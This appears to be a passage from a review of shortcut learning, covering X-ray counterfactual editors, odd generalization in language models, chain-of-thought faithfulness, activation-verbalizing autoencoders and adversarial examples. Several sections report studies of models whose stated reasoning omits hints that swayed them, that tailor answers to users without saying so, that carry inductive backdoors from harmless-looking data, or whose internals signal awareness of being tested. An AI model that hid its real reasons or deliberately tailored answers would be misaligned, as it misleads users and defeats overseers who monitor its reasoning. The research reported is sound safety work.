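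Changing the view changed 11% of the models' answers about fluid when there was no planted link, and 47% with the strongest link. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, which revealed little of the problem. A stratified test might have found it too, but only with enough patients for every combination of view and disease. When the researchers added view-changed X-rays to the training data, changing the view changed 11.5% of answers under the strongest link, compared with 59.3% for an uncorrected model in the same comparison.

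### Changes that nobody asked for

These results depend on the editor changing the view and nothing else. In a separate check of the method, a classifier gave the original answer about fluid for only 73% of X-rays whose view had been changed. Either the editor had sometimes altered the fluid as well, or the classifier was sensitive to the view. An imperfect editor could explain some of the 11%, but it is much less likely to explain the rise to 47% as the planted link grew stronger.

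An editor trained on hospital data can pick up the same misleading patterns as the models it is supposed to test. If patients who can't stand usually have chest tubes, an editor asked to change the view might also add a tube. A model that then changed its answer might be responding to the tube rather than the view. Xing and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor causes this problem, but concede that real data probably violate that assumption. Their editor also altered images slightly when asked to change nothing.

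In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) measured how often image editors make unrequested changes. They tested three earlier editors and their own on 2,400 requests to add or remove a disease. The earlier editors changed something else in 7% to 9% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the new one. In a smaller check, two readers who didn't know which editor had made each image found unrequested changes in 7.1% of images from the best earlier editor and 1.7% of those from the new one. Afaq and Raza ran the earlier editors themselves, and all the images came from Boston, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

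Their editor has an advantage partly because it identifies the area the request concerns and copies the original pixels back everywhere else, so a change to the left lung can't move a pacemaker on the right. This doesn't help when the edit has to change the whole image, as it does when changing the view.

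## Odd conclusions by language models

The wording of a text can suggest roughly when its author lived, what language they normally speak and what kind of answer they expect. A language model can pick up these clues in training and then draw conclusions that its developers neither wanted nor expected.

### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on a small dataset that taught it to use outdated names for bird species. Afterwards, the model also answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

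Outdated names are good evidence that a text comes from the 19th century, since most people who used them lived long ago. Suppose the odds that a text comes from the 19th century are 1 to 10,000, and each outdated name is ten times as likely in such a text as in a modern one. After four names the odds are even, and after eight they are 10,000 to 1 in favor.

However, this calculation wrongly treats each name as independent evidence. A modern historian copying names from an old book would also use one outdated name after another, so the eighth name hardly helps distinguish the historian from a Victorian. The dataset also fits the much narrower rule of using old names for birds and changing nothing else, which is probably what a developer who put together such a dataset would want.

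It is reasonable to infer that someone in the 19th century wrote the training examples, but the model overreaches when it relies on that inference to answer someone who asks about recent inventions today. A developer who tested the model only on bird names would not notice the problem. The paper also shows that an attacker could use the same effect to corrupt a model with training data that looks harmless.

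*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. Anthropic's researchers found faulty fine-tuning data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. If some of those pairs had an English prompt and a Russian response, the model had some reason to treat people who write in English as Russian speakers, even though that conclusion was absurd for this user.

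### Sentence structure as a shortcut

Models can also respond to the grammar of a sentence rather than its meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes sentences by the sequence of their parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same structure but makes no sense. A model answered "France" to both.

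A model that answers "France" to a question about Paris may have learned that questions with this structure ask for a country, or it may produce "France" whenever the input contains "Paris". To find out whether models learn such structures, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the open language model OLMo 2 on 21,606 sentences made from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence structure. They then tested the models on facts in their usual structure and in one borrowed from another type of fact. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and in another test rephrased the whole sentence.

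This table shows the accuracy of the largest model.

| | Original words | Synonyms | Opposite words | Random words | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual structure** | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| **Borrowed structure** | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

All three models mostly failed with random words, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical. The results with opposite words are better evidence, because the model completed the sentence with the same fact almost every time even though these words changed its meaning. Accuracy fell by more than half when the same names appeared in a borrowed structure, so the model wasn't just pairing names from memory.

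However, the researchers had deliberately made the training sentences vague. One sentence about countries states only that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country, and the sentences for other types of fact are equally neutral. The structure therefore helped indicate which type of fact to supply, so it made sense for a model to learn it. The experiment shows that models can learn to link a structure to a type of fact, but not how often they rely on such a link when the words make the question clear.

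Shaib and colleagues found weaker evidence in models they had not fine-tuned themselves. In one test, the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative, following instructions from a public training collection. The researchers sorted the instructions by whether the model had answered correctly with them, then replaced some of the words with synonyms. A version of OLMo 2 scored 0.85 on instructions that had worked before and 0.48 on those that had not, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But this sorting makes some gap likely, because an instruction that failed for any reason will probably fail again after a few changes of wording. The researchers also call their GPT-4o results speculative, since they could not confirm that OpenAI had trained it on this collection.

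### Asking nearly the same question

Users usually can't see a model's training data, but they can ask the model the same question in several ways. If the answer changes, either the wording affected it or the model's answers vary by chance.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes two scores for such tests: the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, and the share it gets right in every wording. The paper calls the difference the reliability gap and treats the first score as a rough upper limit on what the model knows. That limit is very loose for questions with few possible answers. A model guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would get at least one of five wordings right 97% of the time, and all five right 3% of the time.

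*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on a similar idea. Its 544 questions are easy for most people and come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the questions, they averaged 85.8% and scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Some of the weaker models dropped much more. Across all 18, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

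For the best models, the lower score is less alarming than it looks. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right

$$0.97^4 \approx 89\%$$

of the time. The consistent score may therefore mostly show what an error rate of 3% means for someone who needs the right answer every time.

The questions in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark are not typical of what people ask. The researchers looked at social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and a failure would seem absurd. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding implausible errors, but it can't show how common they are in ordinary use. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less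 than it did with text. Many of the errors may therefore come from misreading the picture rather than from a misleading cue.

A model can also be consistently right for the wrong reason. The horse Hans would have done well on rephrased sums, because he watched the questioner, who knew the answer however the question was worded. Variants of a question can expose a shortcut only if they change the cue the model relies on, as the borrowed sentence structures did.

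### Asking a model for its reasons

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This text can read fluently without reliably showing what led to the answer, as when models describe images they were not given, so people cannot depend on it to find the shortcuts a model used.

Researchers often test a language model's stated reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

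Young repeated the test on 498 questions with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate depended on the hint and on the model, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

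| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation** | 650 | 35.5% |
| **A Stanford professor believes this answer** | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| **The question's data tags contain this answer** | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| **The automatic grader expects this answer** | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| **Someone got this answer by unauthorised access** | 3,232 | 79.4% |

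These percentages depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The model may also have changed.

The results also depend on the judging method. For the figures in the table, a language model judged whether the reasoning gave the hint as a basis for the answer. For the professor hint, a method that started with a keyword search gave 97.3%, compared with the language model's 53.9%. Apparently the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but much less often gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

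The lowest figure, for the hint about an earlier conversation, may be too low. When Young moved the target answer to the top of the list without adding any text, models switched to it in 186 cases. Some of these switches may have been random, because small changes to a question can change an uncertain model's answer. If as many of the 650 cases for the earlier-conversation hint were random switches, they would make up more than a quarter of the total, and leaving the hint out of the reasoning would have been accurate in those cases.

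Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which gave them little reason to discuss anything else in the final answer. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

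### When the reasoning leaves something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't make the reasoning false. A short text can't include everything that affected an answer, so it may be accurate but incomplete. For some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning texts that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. When they let models reason at greater length, the hint appeared far more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning even when the text never mentions it. For example, a hint that the answer is B might lead a model to look for arguments for B, which might then determine the answer.

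This is a fair objection to counting mentions, but it doesn't help anyone find the shortcut. A reader who sees only the arguments for B can't tell that the model looked for them because of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model argued for the same answer to two contradictory questions. If a model answers "yes" both to whether river A is longer than river B and to whether B is longer than A, at least one of its arguments must be wrong, even if each looks good alone. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, though not entirely.

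In practice, the information that sways an assistant may come from an email or a web page. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained either a direct summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, such as a search of the user's files.

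Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to those views. For all 15 models, this was less common when the evidence came from a tool than when identical text came from the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the views. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of all answers that matched the user's views without such a decision in the reasoning was higher for every model when the evidence came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the user's message and the tool by at most 7 points.

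Some of this difference may not come from a flaw in the reasoning. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's views. The researchers ran each scenario with two opposing user views, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match about half the time, and its reasoning would be right not to mention tailoring. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence, but that doesn't prove that the evidence caused each match. If models pay less attention to tool output, they could also state less often that they decided to tailor their answers, without hiding anything.

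A model's reasoning can be informative even when its answer is bad. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) analysed what models wrote when instructed to represent a source faithfully. In 65.1% of cases, Claude argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. In GPT-4o's most common failure, it discussed the structure of the document in its reasoning and never mentioned the departure. A reader who knows the original instruction can see from Claude's reasoning what went wrong, but one who doesn't may find the reasoning responsible and sensible.

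*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. It still supports using chains of thought for monitoring, which seems right. If the reasoning mentions a suspicious hint, that is worth following up, but the model may also have used a hint it didn't mention.

### Turning internal states into text

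Researchers can also try to bypass the model's own account and describe its internal state directly. At each layer of the network, the model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld examine, turn activations into English using two adapted copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

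Training rewards the two copies for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original activation $h$. The usual score is the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructions capture:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

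Šekrst and Geld argue that a good score shows only that the description identifies the activation. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to work from. The second part, which is the actual explanation, could be false without lowering the score much, as long as its wording leads to a similar activation. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him without knowing what he did that night.

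Anthropic's own tests support part of this argument. When its researchers removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false ones, so the reconstructor was getting useful information from the related claims even though they were wrong. The rate of invented details also did not fall during training. These tests covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

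Other researchers have found similar problems. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which descriptions of activations identified the right one among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers that read the activations directly were better at sorting them into categories. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), researchers trained verbalizers and reconstructors in an artificial setting where they knew the correct descriptions. The pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Anthropic checked its own system for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and found little evidence of them, so the problem may be less serious there.

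The descriptions can still be useful. They revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English speaker as Russian, and the faulty training data then confirmed it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to models that others had fine-tuned to conceal a word. The researchers recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's. In both examples, people could check the description against a known fact.

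When researchers have no known fact against which to check a description of an activation, they can change the activation and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, a description suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference to alter Claude's internal state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the activation affected the choice of rhyme.

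It is harder to check whether a model believes that someone is testing it. When Anthropic's researchers made prompts more realistic, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned testing less often, as expected. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation might represent only how artificial the prompt looks, which would give the same result. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirming them by other methods. Such confirmation is often unavailable for hidden beliefs and goals, which are among the things researchers most want to detect.

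## Why data alone cannot separate a real pattern from a shortcut

When two features always occur together, as tests and artificial-looking prompts nearly do, collecting more data of the same kind can't separate them.

### Two rules that fit equally well

Bell and Wang's *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2026) uses the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. People usually photograph cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose that every cow in the training data is on grass and every camel is on sand.

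| Photograph | In the training data | Answer if the model goes by the animal | Answer if it goes by the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cow on grass** | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| **Camel on sand** | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| **Cow on sand** | No | Cow | Camel |
| **Camel on grass** | No | Camel | Cow |

The two rules agree on every training photograph and on every held-back photograph from the same source. So do infinitely many others. Let $a$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let $b$ be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A model can answer "cow" whenever

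$$w\,a + (1-w)\,b > 0$$

and it will be right about all these photographs for any $w$ between 0 and 1, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why more photographs don't help:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{animal rule})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{background rule})}$$

A rule that recognizes cows and a rule that recognizes grass predict the label of a cow on grass equally well, so no number of such photographs changes the odds between the two rules. Any preference between them has to come from elsewhere, such as what the developer knows about cows.

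One photograph of a cow on sand is more informative than all the photographs of cows on grass. If each rule allows for 5% exceptions, the label "cow" has a probability of 0.95 under the animal rule and 0.05 under the background rule, which multiplies the odds in favor of the animal rule by 19. A second such photograph raises the factor to 361.

In real datasets, the link between animal and background is usually imperfect. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show an animal on the wrong background, those 100 can distinguish a model that recognizes the animal from one that relies on the background. But the model that relies on the background is still right 99% of the time, and a developer who looks only at average accuracy will probably be satisfied.

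Data from a new environment can help expose a shortcut even if the new environment only weakens the link between the shortcut and the correct answer. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one country and 70% of those from another, while the animal's outline gives the right answer 85% of the time in both. In the first country alone, the background looks like the better feature. With data from both, a researcher can see that only the outline is equally reliable in the two places. A second country where the background also matched 95% of the time would not expose the shortcut, which is why DeGrave and colleagues worried about confounders that two hospitals share.

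An intervention can also help separate a real pattern from a shortcut. If a researcher pastes a cow into a beach photo and the model answers "camel", the model is relying on the background. This test shows which rule the model follows, but the researcher knows which rule is right only because a cow is still a cow on a beach. When a model relies on a faint texture in an X-ray, nobody may know whether the patient would still be ill without it. To find out, researchers have to change something in the world, not just in the image. For example, to expose the asthma rule this way, doctors would have had to give some asthmatic patients ordinary care, which would have been unethical.

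### Equal scores, different models

When several rules fit the training data, which one a model learns can be partly random. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

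One of their illustrations is an epidemic. Early on, when almost nobody is immune, the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$r = \beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of people each patient infects per day and $D$ is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts reveal $r$ but neither $\beta$ nor $D$. A rate of 0.2 per day fits patients who infect 0.4 people a day for 5 days, and equally well patients who infect 0.25 people a day for 20 days. In the standard model of an epidemic, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second. More precise early counts would not help a government decide how many hospital beds to prepare, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

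D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained the same kind of network several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models were about equally accurate on the usual tests, but their accuracy differed on corrupted images and on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Models that processed text also differed in how much they relied on gender cues.

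These differences can't come from the data or the design of the network, because the models shared both. A developer who picks the model with the best test score may therefore be choosing almost at random how well it will handle a new camera. If one of the models handles the new camera well, the developer can find it without inventing a better training method, but only by anticipating that camera and testing all the models on photographs from it.

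### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more general form of this problem, which he called the "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald is also grue, so the emeralds examined so far fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the two statements predict different colours after the date. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects Goodman's riddle to machine learning.

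Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems like a trick word with a date built into it depends on the words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date or green after it) would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards, so "green" would seem like the trick word. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in how they already classify things, which might be a historical accident.

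The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice some similarities and ignore others, because those who noticed useful ones survived more often. This gives people some reason, though only a practical one, to trust their sense of what belongs together. Quine expected sciences to stop relying on that sense as they matured.

Quine's answer offers little help with neural networks, which have no such ancestry. Training tends to favour simple patterns, but this can lead a network to rely on a clean background as easily as on a bird. Quine's answer also offers people little help with retinas or tissue slides, because no ancestor's survival depended on reading them.

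The emeralds are a harder case than the cows in one respect, because nobody can yet examine an emerald from after the date, whereas anyone can look for a cow on a beach. Some shortcuts are more like the emeralds. If a model will fail only on next year's scanners, the data that would expose the shortcut do not exist yet.

### The mislabelled photographs

People can see both the cow and the grass, but networks may also use patterns that people can't see. Researchers suspected this because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In a well-known case that Buckner describes, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers thought that such errors came from random noise that the networks had memorised.

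Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered images exploit patterns that really do predict the answer. Take a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and let $f(x)$ be the value of a feature in image $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the most damaging small change $\delta$ to the image:

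$$\text{useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all images. For example, an animal's outline might average 0.8, and the worst small change might lower that to 0.7. A faint texture might average 0.5, but the worst change could lower it to −1.5. The texture helps with ordinary images but gives the wrong answer on altered ones. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on unaltered images, so it does not discourage using the texture.

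To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only reliable guide to the right answer:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They assigned each training photograph a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
3. They changed each photograph very slightly, in whatever way made the network assign it to the new class.
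4. They labelled the changed photograph with the new class. To a person, it was still obviously a dog, now with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network on only these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine classes. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

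| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary, with correct labels** | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| **Altered, with random new labels** | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| **Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule** | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A person who learned from these training photographs would do no better than guessing if the labels were random, and much worse if they followed the fixed rule, because the person would learn to call every dog a cat.

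The fixed rule recreates the problem of the cows and camels. Every training photograph labelled "cat" looks like a dog and contains the faint pattern that the first network associates with cats. A new network can learn either "what looks like a dog is a cat" or "what has the faint cat pattern is a cat", and both fit the training data. Ordinary test photographs separate the two rules because a real dog looks like a dog and has the faint dog pattern, so only the first rule would call it a cat. The 43.7% shows that the new network often followed the faint pattern, even though an obvious visible cue fitted the labels equally well.

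The result also helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. If different networks learn the same faint patterns from similar data, changing those patterns will fool all of the networks.

### Replies to the experiment

The journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of these researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both rebuilt the experiment and got the same effect. The later disagreement is mostly about what the effect means.

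Goh looked into a simpler explanation, that changing a dog's photograph so that a network classifies it as a cat might also make it very slightly more like a cat in ways that people could see if the change were larger. A new network could learn from these traces across thousands of photographs. Goh found that this contributed a little when the new labels were random, but found no evidence of it when they followed the fixed rule. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) checked the same explanation for universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. Visible features again accounted for some of what a new network could learn, but a small part remained unexplained.

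In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He made changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained the same way, still gave the right answer. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule, limiting the change to each pixel in one version and the total change to the image in another.

| Limit and method | Changes that fool another network | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the wrong label from the fixed rule |
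|---|---|---|---|
| **Per pixel, usual method** | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| **Per pixel, Nakkiran's method** | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| **Total, usual method** | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| **Total, Nakkiran's method** | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's method, the new network learned almost entirely from what the photographs looked like, so it labeled dogs as cats. Whether an adversarial example exploits a real pattern therefore depends on the method used to make it.

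Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example exploits such a pattern, and that their own networks had followed the faint patterns more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for the usual method are consistent with this when the limit is on the total change, but not when it is per pixel. The faint patterns are real in both cases, since 23.7% is well above what a network that followed only the visible cue would get, but how strongly a network prefers them depends on details such as how the change is limited.

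Eric Wallace, another respondent, showed that a new network can also learn to classify ordinary images by training on a first network's mistakes, or on its labels for unrelated images. Wrong labels can apparently transfer much of what the first network learned. This makes the original result less specific to adversarial examples, but the new network could still score well only if what it learned was present in ordinary photographs.

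### How invisible are the invisible patterns?

The faint patterns could be accidents of how the data was collected, unrelated to the animals, or they could be small parts of what people see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many are small parts of what people see. For example, a network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose. The texture is part of the dog, but a tiny change to the image can disrupt it, and people would not recognize it on its own.

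To test this, they trained networks on altered and relabelled photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt to keep only the features used by a robust network, one trained to withstand small changes to images. If the faint patterns were unrelated to the visible ones, networks that had learned only faint patterns should do no better than chance.

| | Chance | Trained with random new labels | Trained with a fixed rule |
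|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 10% | 21–23% | 11–14% |
| **ImageNet-9** | 11% | 24–31% | 22–24% |

The ranges cover different degrees of robustness. The networks trained with the fixed rule test Goh's explanation, because any visible features they picked up would push their scores below chance. They scored clearly above chance on ImageNet-9 but only slightly above it on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that some of the faint patterns overlap with visible ones, and the researchers claim no more than that. The rebuilt images may also have kept some faint patterns of their own, because the rebuilding is only approximate.

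*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds that some adversarial examples use predictive patterns and others are mere faults of a network. It also argues that robust features contain useful non-robust ones. If so, training a network only on images rebuilt from robust features often won't remove these faint patterns, because they are part of the robust features.

A simpler reason for caution about all these results is that the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so both could share a trace of how people gathered or compressed the pictures, like the background noise in the Alzheimer's recordings. The experiment shows that networks use faint patterns that are not just memorised noise, but not that these patterns would help with photographs from somewhere else. In the discussion that Engstrom and colleagues summarise, Justin Gilmer and Dan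 Hendrycks accordingly treat the use of such patterns as a special case of networks relying on superficial correlations.

### Lens flare and bird plumage

Buckner thinks that a feature in data can be an artefact, as well as a real pattern or random noise. An artefact helps with prediction, but the method of observation produced it. For example, bright spots called lens flare can appear in a picture when a photographer points a camera near the sun. The spots indicate where the light is and how strong it is, but their shape depends on the lens and matches nothing in the scene.

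Artefacts also occur in mathematics and in people. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not lower. The overshoot can be used to locate the jump, but it gives a misleading height for the signal there. Buckner used to get the shimmering visual disturbance of a migraine on one forest road in Germany, probably from sunlight flickering through the trees. During that time it happened nowhere else, so it perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it was not part of the forest.

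A pattern that people can't see may still be real. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour-sensitive cell in the eye and can see striking contrasts in feathers that look plain to people. Buckner concludes that people should neither trust nor dismiss a network's inscrutable features until there is a theory of which kinds of artefact networks produce and why. He proposes working towards one by tracing each kind of feature to the design choices that cause it, and by checking whether very different methods find the same feature and whether changing the feature has the expected effects.

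Knowing the cause of a pattern helps a tester choose which conditions to change. The researchers had added the blue borders to the aeroplane pictures themselves, so once they knew about the problem, they could predict which change would expose it. Lens flare changes with the lens, so a tester can try a different lens. Without such knowledge, a tester has no basis for choosing which of the endless possible conditions to try first.

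Agreement between methods can rule out an artefact of one method, but not one that is already in the data. Networks of different designs all find the faint patterns in CIFAR-10, but they all learn from the same photographs. If the patterns come from how people collected those photographs, every network will find them. Agreement also can't settle how networks recognise race from X-rays, because the technician's settings may be part of the explanation. To settle that, the comparison has to include X-rays taken in different ways.

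An intervention test that asks whether changing a feature changes the disease would reject good evidence, because most diagnosis works from an effect back to its cause. Suppressing a cough doesn't cure the infection that causes it, but the cough is still a legitimate sign of infection. It makes more sense to ask whether the feature disappears when the disease does. Buckner allows that requiring a feature to have causal power may be too strict for some sciences, which may have to settle for a pattern that holds across many situations.

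Buckner's main example, the prediction of how proteins fold, suggests that a theory of artefacts isn't always necessary. DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the leading analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner suggests that such systems may rely on features that people can't understand. But whatever features a system uses, scientists can compare the shape it predicts with one measured in the laboratory. A theory of artefacts matters more where nobody can check the individual answers, or where someone wants to know in advance which proteins a system will get wrong.

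Buckner also points out that whether something is an artefact depends on what people want it for. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares. A viewer can take them as a sign of how bright the future is, but would be wrong to take one for a weapon.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Machine learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, kept 287, and sorted them by the reasons given for objecting to a correlation, counting a paper under more than one reason where needed.

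| A model should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **hold for unseen data** | 126 | 44% |
| **are relevant to the task** | 104 | 36% |
| **do no harm** | 80 | 28% |
| **a person would use for the same task** | 53 | 18% |
| **are causal** | 12 | 4% |

Many papers never defined the term, so Bell and Wang had to infer the reason from context, and other readers might have sorted some papers differently. Even so, the figure for causes is strikingly low. This is because establishing a cause usually requires changing something and seeing what happens, and most researchers only have a fixed collection of data.

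The same inference can be spurious in one of these senses and sound in another. Nights with a bright moon tend to have a large difference between high and low tide. Moonlight doesn't move the sea, so a statistician would call the link spurious. But the phase of the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the size of the tides, so brightness will remain a fairly good predictor of the tides.

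Software that filters abusive comments has the opposite problem. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so a comment that mentions one is more likely to be abusive. This correlation is real and stable. Suppose 500 of a website's comments mention such a group and 300 of those are abusive. A filter that removes all 500 is right more often than not, but it also removes 200 comments that aren't abusive, many of them probably written by members of the group. Relying on this correlation is harmful even though it passes the most popular test in the table.

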